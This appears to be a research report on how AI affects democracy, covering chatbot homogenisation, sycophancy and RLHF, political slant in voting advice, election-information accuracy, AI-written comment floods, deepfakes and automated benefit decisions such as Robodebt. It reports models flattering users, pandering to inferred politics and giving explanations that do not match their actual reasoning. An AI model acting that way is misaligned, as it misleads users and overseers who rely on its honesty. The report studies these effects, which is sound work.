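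Real voters were also never independent, because they share newspapers, parties and families. A chatbot that drew people away from a misleading newspaper could make their errors less alike. Many political questions have no correct answer, so the theorem applies best to the factual parts of a decision, such as whether a rent cap would reduce house building.

People also tend to treat related sources as if they were independent, which Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, call correlation neglect. Someone who hears the same claim from three friends may feel that three people have independently confirmed it, even if all three asked the same AI assistant.

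### More uniform writing

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues trace homogenisation to the way companies train models, which rewards answers that people find helpful and safe and so narrows the range of answers a model gives. They expect the political effect to be subtle. Research on older media found that outlets rarely changed people's minds but did influence which issues they noticed and how they understood them. Rivals can attack a newspaper's slant because it is public, whereas a chatbot's framing of an issue appears in millions of private conversations.

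The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from the petition site Change.org, which gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) uses this delay to separate the tool's effect from other trends. It estimates that AI wrote more than half of the petitions in the countries that had the tool. Petitions became about 50 words longer, and their average similarity to one another rose by 23 percent. Independent raters thought the writing was better, but the petitions were no more likely to attract a comment or ten signatures.

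Everyone on Change.org used the same model with the same hidden instructions, so the 23 percent is probably higher than it would be among people using different assistants in their own ways. But switching between assistants may not help much. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political questions, then edited a version written by Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT until it reflected their opinion. A separate group of 10,017 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing which were which.

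Readers saw the AI-assisted writers as more alike on 22 of 29 measures, including how confident and how educated they seemed. They also judged these writers' opinions to be more extreme, by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale. The three models changed readers' impressions in the same direction on nearly every measure, so in the terms of the jury example, they were closer to one source than to four independent ones.

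The writers edited the AI's paragraph only 23 percent of the time and preferred it to their own in 63 percent of cases, although most said they would not want AI to make them seem more extreme. Warning them about this made no reliable difference. Röttger and colleagues could reduce the distortion by generating several drafts and selecting among them, but writers then liked the text less.

Both studies measured what people wrote or how they came across, but people can put their names to text they didn't write without changing their minds. The closest evidence on belief is a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite. In that experiment, the stated views of people who wrote with help from an opinionated model moved towards the model's position.

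Competition might eventually push AI systems toward more varied output, since a model that always produces the same ideas is of little use for research. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept this but doubt that the variety will extend to government letters, legal work or everyday questions, where people want safe and consistent answers.

### Why assistants agree with their users

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and endorse their views. It comes partly from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the assistant towards answers that the reward model scores highly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces the problem to the comparisons. If people tend to pick answers that accept the user's premise,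 the reward model learns to give agreement high scores, and the assistant learns to agree even when the premise is false.

A small bias can grow a great deal on the way. In the standard form of this training, the odds of the assistant giving answer A over answer B get multiplied by

e^((*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ)/*β*),

where *r*ₐ and *r*ᵦ are the two answers' scores and *β* sets how firmly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If raters pick an agreeable answer over a correct one 60 percent of the time, the usual reward model gives the agreeable answer a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), and the odds get multiplied by 1.5^(1/*β*). With *β* at 0.2, a model that started out giving the two answers equally often would end up giving the agreeable one 88 percent of the time. The inputs are invented, but the amplification is a property of the method.

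Political conversations are especially prone to sycophancy, because raters usually have no agreed answer to check responses against. Companies can correct the worst cases, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too sycophantic, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think the incentive toward sycophancy remains.

Assistants can also pick up a user's politics from hints. *AI Pandering* (2026) used language models to play users of different political types, who discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT and Grok. None of these simulated users stated an ideology, yet the chatbots moved towards the user's starting view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. Memory may make this worse. Researchers at Penn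 State and MIT followed 38 people's everyday chatbot use for two weeks and found that stored details about a user can make a chatbot more likely to agree with them.

### Whether agreement hardens opinions

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made participants' attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that disagreed had the opposite effect. Participants preferred the sycophantic chatbots and considered them unbiased. The change in attitudes came from one-sided facts, while the flattery mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This suggests that a chatbot with a neutral tone could still harden views if it left out the other side's evidence.

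Personal disputes show a similar pattern. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. A single sycophantic conversation left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

The main counter-evidence comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), which gave 1,500 people a series of decisions drawn from 30 tasks, including investing money, sharing it with a stranger and supporting public policies. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to an ordinary chatbot, some talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic, and some decided without a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, giving 63 percent more arguments for the participant's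 leaning than against it. Yet people who started on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chatbot. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82 percent expected AI advice to push the sides apart.

The extra-sycophantic chatbot brought people together less, but it did not drive them apart. Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect some flattery and discount it, while still learning from the facts and counterarguments the chatbot provides. Participants also found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. This is compatible with the preference Rathje and colleagues found, because people may like some agreement but dislike too much.

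Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what the studies compared. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, Rathje and colleagues found no effect from standard models, and the shifts came from versions built to be especially agreeable or disagreeable. One conversation with an ordinary assistant therefore seems unlikely to harden most people's politics. Neither experiment tests the situation that most worries Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, in which someone talks for months to the same assistant, which remembers what they said, and stops hearing from people who disagree.

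Reinforcement would also do a different kind of damage from homogenisation. If an assistant merely repeated each voter's opinion, everyone would vote as before and the jury calculation would stay at 84 percent. But deliberation before the vote would suffer, because people who are too sure of themselves have little reason to listen.

### Political slant in voting advice

A shared source does most harm when its errors all point the same way. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, tested this with survey answers from 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 election. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash each person's position on taxes, immigration and climate policy, along with how much each issue mattered to that person, and had the model recommend a party. They then scored how well any party *j* fitted the voter with the formula

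fit = −Σ *w*ᵢ × |*x*ᵢ − *z*ᵢⱼ|,

where *x*ᵢ is the voter's position on issue *i*, *z*ᵢⱼ is the party's position as judged by experts, and *w*ᵢ is the issue's importance to the voter. A perfect match scores zero.

For a slim majority of voters, Gemini recommended a party that matched their views on these issues better than the one they had voted for. It recommended a worse match in just over 10 percent of cases. People with little formal education or interest in politics gained most. But Gemini recommended the far-right AfD about one and a half times as often as the formula did, and it hardly ever recommended two smaller parties, Die Linke and the BSW. If voters had followed this advice, it would have tilted the election.

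Three issues are a weak basis for choosing a party, as Atkinson and Saproza acknowledge, and their benchmark depends on the experts' placements. The result still shows how hard it is to give a model a single political label. According to UnHerd (2026), the Financial Times columnist John Burn-Murdoch classed Gemini as centre-left in an analysis of chatbots' answers, but Gemini's errors in this test favoured the far right.

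Some developers try to keep their models from endorsing anyone, but Atkinson and Saproza found that the models they tested would usually name a party when pressed. Just before the midterms, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were recommending candidates to Americans.

### Accuracy on voting rules

Questions about how to vote have correct answers, so auditors can check what chatbots say. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, evaluated 2,400 answers collected from six models in June 2026. Of the English answers to ordinary voter questions, 29 percent were incomplete, outdated or wrong, and 12 percent could have seriously misled a voter. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89 percent of the time, compared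 with 61 percent for Meta's Muse Spark. Muse Spark twice dated the election 4 November, a day late.

Only 55 percent of answers in Spanish were accurate and complete, compared with 71 percent in English. The models did better when a question contained a false claim about elections, and none endorsed such claims more than 4 percent of the time in English. De la Fuente and colleagues chose ten states with recent rule changes or disputes, so the error rates are probably higher than they would be in a national sample.

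States United, an election integrity organisation, found better results for ChatGPT and Google's AI search. Factual errors fell from 7–8 percent of answers in autumn 2025 to none in early 2026. However, the second round covered only three states, and the answers often left out information. When asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT gave an incomplete list 89 percent of the time, and it mentioned the state's official election site in only 39 percent of all its answers.

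At the other extreme, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36 percent of chatbots' election answers. Differences between the models alone can't explain such a wide gap between these audits, which also used different questions and counted different things as failures. So none of them gives a general error rate for chatbots.

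The audits also don't measure whether errors are independent, which the jury example requires. De la Fuente and colleagues asked each question only once per model and language, and they note that a model can answer differently the next time. If Muse Spark gives the wrong election date to one user in fifty at random, the few people misinformed are scattered and their friends may correct them, but if it gives the wrong date to every user in Ohio who asks, they could all miss the vote. Repeating each question a hundred times would show whether a model's errors are random or consistent.

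### Chatbots compared with other sources

The fair comparison for a chatbot is whatever source a voter would otherwise use, which may not be an official website or a good newspaper. On this comparison, the evidence is more favourable to AI. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports randomised trials with 2,858 people in Britain, who researched topics such as immigration and criminal justice with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups improved equally, coming to believe more true claims and fewer false ones. This held even when the researchers instructed the chatbot to be sycophantic.

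In a column that Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) discusses, Burn-Murdoch makes the bolder claim that social media amplifies radical voices while chatbots do the reverse. He found that all the major chatbots nudge people away from extreme positions and towards moderate views closer to those of experts. UnHerd called his methods questionable. His analysis started from existing survey data, so it is weaker evidence about changes of mind than an experiment that measures people's views before and after they talk to a chatbot.

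If he is right, homogenisation and reduced polarisation may be the same change. Drawing everyone towards expert opinion helps when the experts are right, as the source in the jury example is 90 percent of the time, but it leaves fewer people to object when they are wrong.

It is also unclear how much chatbots are displacing other news sources. The Reuters Institute found that the heaviest news consumers were more than twice as likely to use chatbots for news as people who check the news once a day, and that people on the far left and far right used them more than average. For now, many users are adding a chatbot to the large amount of news they already follow. Atkinson and Saproza hope that chatbots will reach the uninterested voters who gained most in their test, but those voters are still among the least likely to consult one.

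## More machine-written input than institutions can read or check

AI can also distort what officials hear from citizens. Letters and fake recordings now take little effort to produce, but recipients still have to read or check them. A two-page letter takes about five minutes to read, whether its author spent an evening or ten seconds on it.

Filing a comment or an appeal takes time, which keeps the volume close to what government staff can handle. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call this friction, and governments relied on it without planning to. The balance was fragile before AI. After the 2020 US election, activists sent so many public records requests that Maricopa County, Arizona, and other places had to move staff from running elections to finding documents. With AI, one person can send that many requests. Each extra submission also improves the sender's chance of getting noticed,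 so everyone has a reason to send more, even though this slows the queue for everybody else.

Recordings take even more work to check than letters. In March 2022 a crude deepfake, or AI-made clip, showed Ukraine's president calling for surrender. People soon recognised it as fake, but his government still had to spend time rebutting it during the first weeks of a war. A full rebuttal requires finding every version of the fake, tracing its source, producing a reply, and getting that reply to the people who saw the fake.

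### What effort used to show

Polls show politicians what people prefer, but most people know little about most policies. *How AI Threatens Democracy* (Kreps and Kriner, 2023) explains that politicians therefore have good reason to look at letters, which show who cares enough to write. The essay is an early statement of the worry that AI would make letters a misleading signal.

Officials can badly misjudge public feeling even when every letter is genuine. Suppose 50,000 residents dislike a planned road, and 300 of them would spend an hour writing to the council about it, while 10,000 would spend a minute. If AI cuts the time needed to write an equally good letter from an hour to a minute, the council will get 10,000 letters instead of about 300. Opinion in the town has not changed, but a councillor who reads the letters as if they still took an hour to write will think that anger has grown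 more than thirtyfold. A councillor who knows about AI may discount them all, and then the 300 people who care most can no longer show it by writing. In Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, asks, "how do I know what really matters to the public anymore?"

The damage depends on how an institution uses submissions. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US federal agencies make rules, an agency must consider the relevant points in comments but does not have to side with the majority. A flood of comments therefore mostly takes up the agency's reading time. Elected boards and legislators are more likely to treat volume as a sign of support, so a flood can mislead them about what the public wants.

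### A worked example

Suppose an agency has the staff to read 5,000 submissions on a proposed rule, which is about ten weeks' work for one person. If 2,000 considered submissions arrive alone, staff read them all. Now suppose the same 2,000 arrive as part of a total of 100,000, and the rest is AI-written filler. If staff pick 5,000 at random, the number of considered submissions they read will be about

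5,000 × 2,000/100,000 = 100.

In a random 5 percent sample of comments, a point that *m* people raise has roughly a 1 − 0.95^*m* chance of appearing at least once. The chance is 40 percent for ten people and 95 percent for sixty, but only 5 percent for one. Random sampling therefore picks up common complaints but will probably miss the one engineer who has noticed that a required valve fails in cold weather, and rulemaking depends heavily on people like that engineer.

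The agency could try to do better by filtering out AI text or by reading only one submission per person.

| Method | Considered submissions read |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 100 |
| Filter that removes 90% of AI text and 10% of human text | 776 |
| Same filter, if half the considered writers used AI | 463 |
| One submission per person, filler from 500 people | 2,000 |
| One submission per person, filler from 98,000 people | 100 |

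The filter leaves 9,800 pieces of filler and 1,800 considered submissions, and staff can read 43 percent of them. It also discards 200 considered submissions unread. If half the considered writers used AI, staff would read 463 considered submissions, about 417 from people who wrote unaided and 46 from people who had help. Someone who used AI for help with English would be about one-ninth as likely to have their submission read as someone who wrote unaided. Real filters may do worse, since Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note that paraphrasing and light editing make AI text harder to detect.

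Reading only one submission per person works well when a few people send most of the submissions, but it doesn't help when 98,000 real people each press a button on a campaign website. It also requires the agency to know who each submitter is.

Another option is to have an AI system read all 100,000 comments, group them by argument and show staff examples from each group. This could find the engineer's point about the valve. But it could also put an unusual point into a larger group that it resembles, and machine-written comments would still skew the size of each group. US agencies have already started using AI to read comments. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether commenters support a proposed rule. This creates a legal risk because agencies must give reasons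 for their decisions, and nobody can fully inspect how a model reached its conclusions.

An interviewee in *AI and Public Comment* (Erickson 2026) said AI was useful for showing "where to look" in a pile of comments, but not for reporting what was in them. That seems safer, because staff still read the originals. An agency could also measure what its summaries omit by having staff read a few hundred randomly chosen submissions and check whether each point appears in the summary.

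### Floods of comments and letters

People were automating mass public comments before chatbots existed. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received 21.7 million comments on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. One organised campaign against net neutrality generated more than 8 million, and a college student in favour generated 7 million with a script. The manipulation was easy to spot because only 6 percent of the comments were unique and seven texts made up 38 percent of the total.

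Language models remove that clue. In 2020 Kreps and Kriner ran a field experiment, described in their Brookings article *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, to test whether legislators would notice. They sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 US state legislators, some written by students and some by GPT-3, an early language model. The reply rates differed by only 2 percent overall. Legislators replied about equally often to both kinds of email on gun control and health, and somewhat less often to the AI-written ones on policing, taxes and reproductive rights. A reply is weak evidence that anyone believed the email was genuine, since an office may answer all its mail with a template. One legislator became suspicious of an email in which "Rebecca Johnson" called herself a single father, but current models would rarely make that mistake.

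The US tax agency, the IRS, has since dealt with this problem. GAO's *Tax Regulations* (2026), an audit for Congress, describes a 2023 proposal on digital assets that drew 44,821 comments, including some whose writers reported using AI. IRS officials said AI words the same point differently for each person. This makes duplicates harder to find, and the officials said they must consider every unique comment, whether or not AI wrote it. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking* warns that advocates could exploit this to delay a rule they dislike.

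Yet the IRS told GAO that neither this flood nor another of nearly 30,000 comments substantially changed its timetable, because it had enough staff at the time. At five minutes each, 44,821 comments take about two years of one person's work, which a large agency can handle. So far, the evidence does not show that floods of comments paralyse federal rulemaking. It is weaker evidence about how well agencies review comments, since an agency can finish on time and still miss an important one.

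### Fake grassroots campaigns

Smaller bodies are easier to overwhelm. In June 2025, the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, may have been the target of astroturfing, an organised campaign disguised as spontaneous public opinion. Its board was voting on rules that would set fees for new gas furnaces and water heaters. Agenda items usually draw a handful of comments, but this one drew more than 20,000 opposing emails through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered advocacy. The board rejected the rules 7–5.

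The Los Angeles Times uncovered the campaign in an article that also ran in Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. That headline goes further than the evidence. It is unclear how the campaign used AI, and CiviClick's chief executive says it contacted more than half a million people to get the emails. Agency staff asked about 175 senders whether they had written the emails. Only five answered, and three said they had not. Even if those five were a random sample, the true share of false emails could be from about 15 to 95 percent. The board also faced opposition from almost 40 local governments and a federal prosecutor's warning of a legal challenge. *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (CleanTechnica, 2026) reports that state lawmakers have asked for an investigation.

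In February 2026 a similar dispute broke out in Washington State over a proposed income tax on millionaires. Residents can register support or opposition on the legislature's website without speaking at a hearing. FOX 13 Seattle's *WA lawmakers review duplicate sign-ons on millionaires tax bill* reported that 130,000 names appeared on the list for one House hearing. According to The Spokesman-Review's *State senator, former congressman among those who allege fraudulent opposition* (2026), the listed opponents included a former congressman and one of the bill's sponsors, who both said someone else had entered their names.

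*Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments* (Wilson, 2026) describes the campaign as apparently the first of its kind to use an AI-backed system. But typing someone else's name into a web form does not require AI, and nobody has established how many entries were false. Nearly 200 people had come forward by the time of the hearing, a tiny share of 130,000, though most people would never check the list. Even genuine sign-ins mainly measure how well interest groups organise, as KUOW's *Supporters claim fraudulent sign-ins made Washington's proposed millionaire's tax look unpopular* points out.

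Suspicion also hurt real opponents. State senator John Braun accused Democrats of blaming bots for more than 60,000 earlier sign-ins against the bill, and some people wrote "definitely not a bot" next to their names, though this couldn't prove they were real. Once fake opposition is plausible, lawmakers have an excuse to ignore real opposition they dislike.

### Dismissing true recordings as fake

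Politicians can use the same excuse to dismiss real recordings of themselves. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the benefit of doing so the liar's dividend. The Brennan Center's *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend* explains their theory that people who know deepfakes are realistic will more readily believe a false claim that a real recording is a deepfake.

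Deepfakes have become harder to recognise. In *DF26* (2026), volunteers watched silent five-second clips and correctly identified 76.0 percent of real videos but only 52.6 percent of fakes. On an older collection, they identified 75.5 percent of real videos and 74.5 percent of fakes. The evidential value of a viewer's verdict that a clip is real can be expressed as a ratio, the share of real clips that viewers accept divided by the share of fakes they accept:

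- older fakes: 0.755/0.255 ≈ 3.0
- newer fakes: 0.760/0.474 ≈ 1.6.

A viewer's verdict of "real" used to triple the odds that a clip was genuine, and now it raises them by only 60 percent. A longer clip with sound might give viewers more evidence.

It is less clear whether liars benefit. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, who learned about real political scandals and then read responses that the researchers had invented for the politicians. When participants read about the scandal, a claim that it was fake cut the share who opposed the politician from about 44 percent to between 32 and 34 percent. When they watched it on video, the claim raised support in only one of four comparisons. Trust in the media did not fall in either case. But the experiments date from 2021 and 2022, when convincing AI video was much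 rarer.

A newer experiment, reported in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026), did find a liar's dividend for video. In early 2024, a German sample of 182 people, mostly students, watched genuine clips of two American politicians slurring their speech, then read either a claim that the clip was a deepfake or an apology. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership more than a point higher on a seven-point scale.

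But an apology admits the offence, so this comparison mixes the benefit of lying with the harm done by confessing. The researchers estimated that only about a sixth of the gap (0.20 of 1.22 points) came from participants thinking the video was fake. Schiff and colleagues compared making false claims about video with staying silent, which is a better test of whether the lie itself benefits the liar. Someone should repeat that comparison with participants who have seen what AI video looks like in 2026.

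*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines a recording that the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol dismissed as an AI fake in July 2023. Investigations showed it was authentic, yet the public trusted it less than an actual deepfake. The two cases involved different people and claims, so the comparison cannot show that Ardol's denial caused the distrust.

Innocent politicians, by contrast, can lose support over fake videos. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports on research in which this happened even among viewers who suspected a fake, and fact-checks did not fully repair the damage.

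### Ballot initiatives

Public comments only advise officials, but in some places citizens can put a law directly to a vote by collecting enough signatures. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, Altman (2026) argues that AI will make these initiatives cheaper and more frequent because it can draft the legal text, find likely supporters and tailor messages to them. Altman values initiatives as an outlet for public frustration, but fears that voters would face more of them with less debate and fewer civic groups involved.

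Altman illustrates this with a fictional European country in 2029. An AI system identifies public anger about immigration, drafts an initiative for mass deportations, and runs a signature campaign in days rather than the years it would once have taken. Thousands of fake personas then argue for the measure online, and it passes with 58 percent of the vote.

Some steps in this scenario are less plausible than others. AI can draft the text, but drafting is usually a small part of the cost. Where officials check signatures against the voter roll, fake personas cannot sign, so the campaign still has to reach real voters and persuade them to act. The low reply rates for campaign chatbots suggest that this is harder than drafting. A more modest version of Altman's worry seems more likely, in which many small groups that could never afford a lawyer qualify initiatives and voters face twenty measures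 on a ballot instead of five. Voters would then be the ones without enough time to read.

### People who could not write before

Democracy also gains when a small group becomes able to draft an initiative. The old barriers favored people with free time, education and fluent English, as well as those who felt strongly. Kreps and Kriner acknowledge that chatbots can help people deal with a complicated bureaucracy or write to a representative. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) cites work by Sang and Bae showing that consumers increasingly use ChatGPT to draft complaints about companies.

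Courts record what happens to each case, which makes it possible to see who benefits. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, studied about 2.8 million US federal civil filings. The share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.33 percent before ChatGPT's release to 16.94 percent afterwards. It was almost flat before the release and kept climbing after it, which fits the gradual spread of a new tool, but the study cannot show that AI caused the rise.

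Cohen-Sasson then looked for signs of AI drafting in complaints that these plaintiffs had written without a court form, in two large categories of cases. The flagged complaints cited more law and came disproportionately from people with no earlier case in the sample, so they were not just the work of a few habitual litigants. But courts dismissed 61.1 percent of them, compared with 53.6 percent of the others, and the plaintiffs who filed them were no more likely to win. AI may be leading people to file weaker cases, or it may be producing worse complaints for equally good cases.

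In the courts, self-represented filings rose from about 4,150 to 6,420 a quarter, while total filings rose by only 2.9 percent. The mix of filings changed more than the total, but a judge may need longer to find the legal claim in a complaint that no lawyer has checked.

### Identity checks, provenance and random samples

If agencies do nothing, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect them to ration access anyway, through more complex forms or paid priority channels that favour people with money and time. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would require every federal agency to set a policy on computer-generated and mass comments. In California, Cabaldon's SB 1159 would let public bodies ignore feedback from AI systems. IRS officials told GAO that they have no means of telling which comments people wrote with AI, and neither bill solves that problem.

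Identity checks avoid that problem by verifying the sender instead of the text. They would have caught the false names in Washington, but not a real person who sends an AI-written letter. They also reduce anonymity. The federal comment website accepts anonymous submissions, and an employee reporting a safety problem may stay silent if the agency asks for a passport. People without documents or a smartphone may be unable to comment. Some planners favour asking only for a postcode, which deters fewer people, but almost anyone with a mailing list could get past that check.

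Proof of personhood would show that each account belongs to a different person without revealing who, so it could protect anonymity better than a passport check. But somebody has to enrol everyone once, probably with a document or a body scan, and anyone who cannot or will not enrol loses access. People could also sell or lend their credentials to a campaign.

Content provenance works best for recordings. A camera attaches a signed record to each file it creates, and anyone can use that record to check where the file came from and whether someone has altered it. This weakens the liar's dividend, because the owner of a true recording has evidence that it is authentic. However, the record might reveal who filmed a police beating and where, and witnesses with older phones would have no record to attach. If the public came to expect signatures, true recordings without them would be easier to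 dismiss than they are today.

Labels on AI content are a weaker remedy. In an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans, labelling policy messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, although most participants believed the label (Hedrih, 2026, *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*). The participants may still have judged well, since an argument can be good whoever wrote it.

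An institution that wants to know what the public thinks can also ask a random sample of people instead of counting the messages it receives. A campaign cannot flood a poll or a citizens' panel if it cannot choose who takes part. A random sample of 1,000 people gives a margin of error of about three percentage points. Participants can stay anonymous to the public, but the organisers have to know whom they invited. Panels that meet in person also need to pay for participants' time and childcare, or they will mostly hear from people who can spare a weekend.

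Random selection also excludes most of the people who know or care a great deal about an issue. If 2 percent of residents install gas heaters for a living, a random panel of 100 has a 13 percent chance of including none of them. An air-quality board that used such a panel would still need a way for any installer to send comments, and someone with the time to read them.

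## Public decisions made or shaped by AI systems

Governments also use AI to help make decisions about citizens, such as who gets a benefit. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call one danger unauditable authority, meaning power that neither the people affected nor oversight bodies can properly check. They also worry that a government that buys an AI system takes on its developer's values. Other critics object to machines making public decisions even when the decisions are good.

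### A benefit refusal, step by step

Suppose a woman applies for housing benefit, which the law grants to anyone whose income over the past three months was below a limit. A language model reads her application and bank statements, mistakes a $900 loan from her sister for wages, and drafts a refusal. An official approves the draft. The woman gets a letter and has the right to appeal.

The letter may not give the real reason. A model can give an explanation that does not match how it reached its answer, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note that this can also be true of the step-by-step reasoning some models write out before answering. A tribunal can question an official under oath and compare the answers with emails and notes, but nobody has a reliable way to cross-examine a model. Officials also act on hunches they never write down, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concede, but courts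 have centuries of practice at exposing them.

Checking is harder when there are many cases. If the office decides 100,000 claims a year and an official spends 20 minutes checking each one, it needs about 20 full-time staff to do the checking. The office probably bought the model to save on staff costs, so it might allow only two minutes per case, which takes about two people. In two minutes an official can see that the letter is complete, but can't read three months of bank statements.

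Officials may also stop looking for mistakes. Sorota argues in *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* that officials come to override the machine only rarely, partly because their institution discourages it and partly because they forget how, but gives no measurements. A low number of overrides would not prove that officials have stopped checking, since an official working with a model that is right 97 percent of the time should usually agree with it. A better test is to add invented cases with known errors to the queue and count how many the officials catch.

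Suppose an official formally refuses a claim, but a model selected the facts that the official saw. *Automated decision-making*, from the Parliament of Australia, gives a Senate committee's definition that also covers software that only recommends a decision or guides an official through the facts. That definition fits this case better than one based on who signed the refusal letter.

The woman can challenge the refusal effectively only if she can find the mistake. If the letter says that her income was too high but does not mention the $900, she has to guess what the mistake was. The supplier's contract may also keep the model's instructions confidential, so even a tribunal might not see them.

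### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how long a faulty automated system can survive. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, a post on the law blog barnoldlaw (2023), reproduces much of the overview from the final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). The Department of Human Services compared the income that welfare recipients had declared each fortnight with the income their employers had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year. If the figures differed and the recipient did not explain why, software spread the employer's figure evenly across the period and calculated a debt, even though the law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight.

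Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Suppose also that benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight. She had no income while on benefits, so she owes nothing. Averaging spreads her $13,000 over all 26 fortnights, which makes it look as if she earned $500 in each, and produces a debt of

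13 × 0.5 × ($500 − $100) = $2,600.

These figures are invented, but the method is the one the department used, and it could add a 10 percent penalty.

Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacting recipients and, where necessary, their employers. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week. Recipients had to disprove the figures from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online.

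Only about 40 percent of people in the 2015 pilots contacted the department, so it could have expected averaging to produce most of the debts. By 27 January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those in the online system. The debt notices did not explain the calculation.

Officials had several chances to stop:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers doubt that averaging fits the law | The 2015 cabinet proposal omits averaging and says no new law is needed |
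| Early 2017 | Press reports show demonstrably wrong debts | Ministers defend the scheme and attack its critics |
| April 2017 | The Ombudsman investigates, but reports that the debts are accurate on the available information | Ministers cite his report as proof of legality |
| August 2018 | Outside solicitors' draft advice says averaging is not permissible | Nobody finalises or acts on the advice |
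| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that averaging alone cannot prove a debt | The government stops relying on it alone in November |

Appeals did not stop the scheme either. Tribunal members cancelled debts because averaging could not prove them, but the department corrected those individual cases and kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, which made them easier to ignore. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) quotes Commissioner Catherine Holmes, who called the "ineffectiveness of what one might consider institutional checks and balances" disheartening.

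The government eventually repaid 746 million Australian dollars to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. The budget package that contained the scheme was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years. In June 2026 a court approved another $475 million in compensation, and some of those payments will not begin until mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

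Robodebt predates the use of language models in government, and a lawyer said in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* that it "was not technically an AI system". Anyone who knew the method could check the arithmetic, so the department, not the technology, was responsible for the secrecy. We can therefore learn little from Robodebt about explanations that nobody can verify, but it does show that an agency without advanced technology can make more decisions than anyone reviews and ignore the corrections it gets.

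A language model might have avoided the original mistake by reading payslips and noticing that someone had worked for only half the year. It could also have written each person a fluent but wrong explanation, which fewer people might have challenged. Its errors might also have been harder to stop. The averaged debts all had the same legal flaw, so a single test case could end the whole scheme. If a model makes a different mistake in each file, a ruling on one file is little help in judging the others.

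### Language models in government offices

It is unclear how often governments now use language models to decide individual cases. The US health agency's use of generative AI to sort public comments does not determine anyone's benefits. In July 2026, The Nightly's *AI used in public service and federal agencies faces new rules* reported that Australian agencies increasingly use AI for automated decisions, but it did not distinguish language models from other software.

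*Use of automated decision making by government*, from Australia's Attorney-General's Department, identifies 46 instances of legislation that authorises automated decisions, some with detailed safeguards and others with none. From 10 December 2026, agencies and organisations under Australia's Privacy Act will have new disclosure duties about automated decisions, which MinterEllison's *OAIC seeks feedback on automated decision making* (2026) describes. These disclosures may make it clearer which systems agencies are using.

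### Values that come with the model

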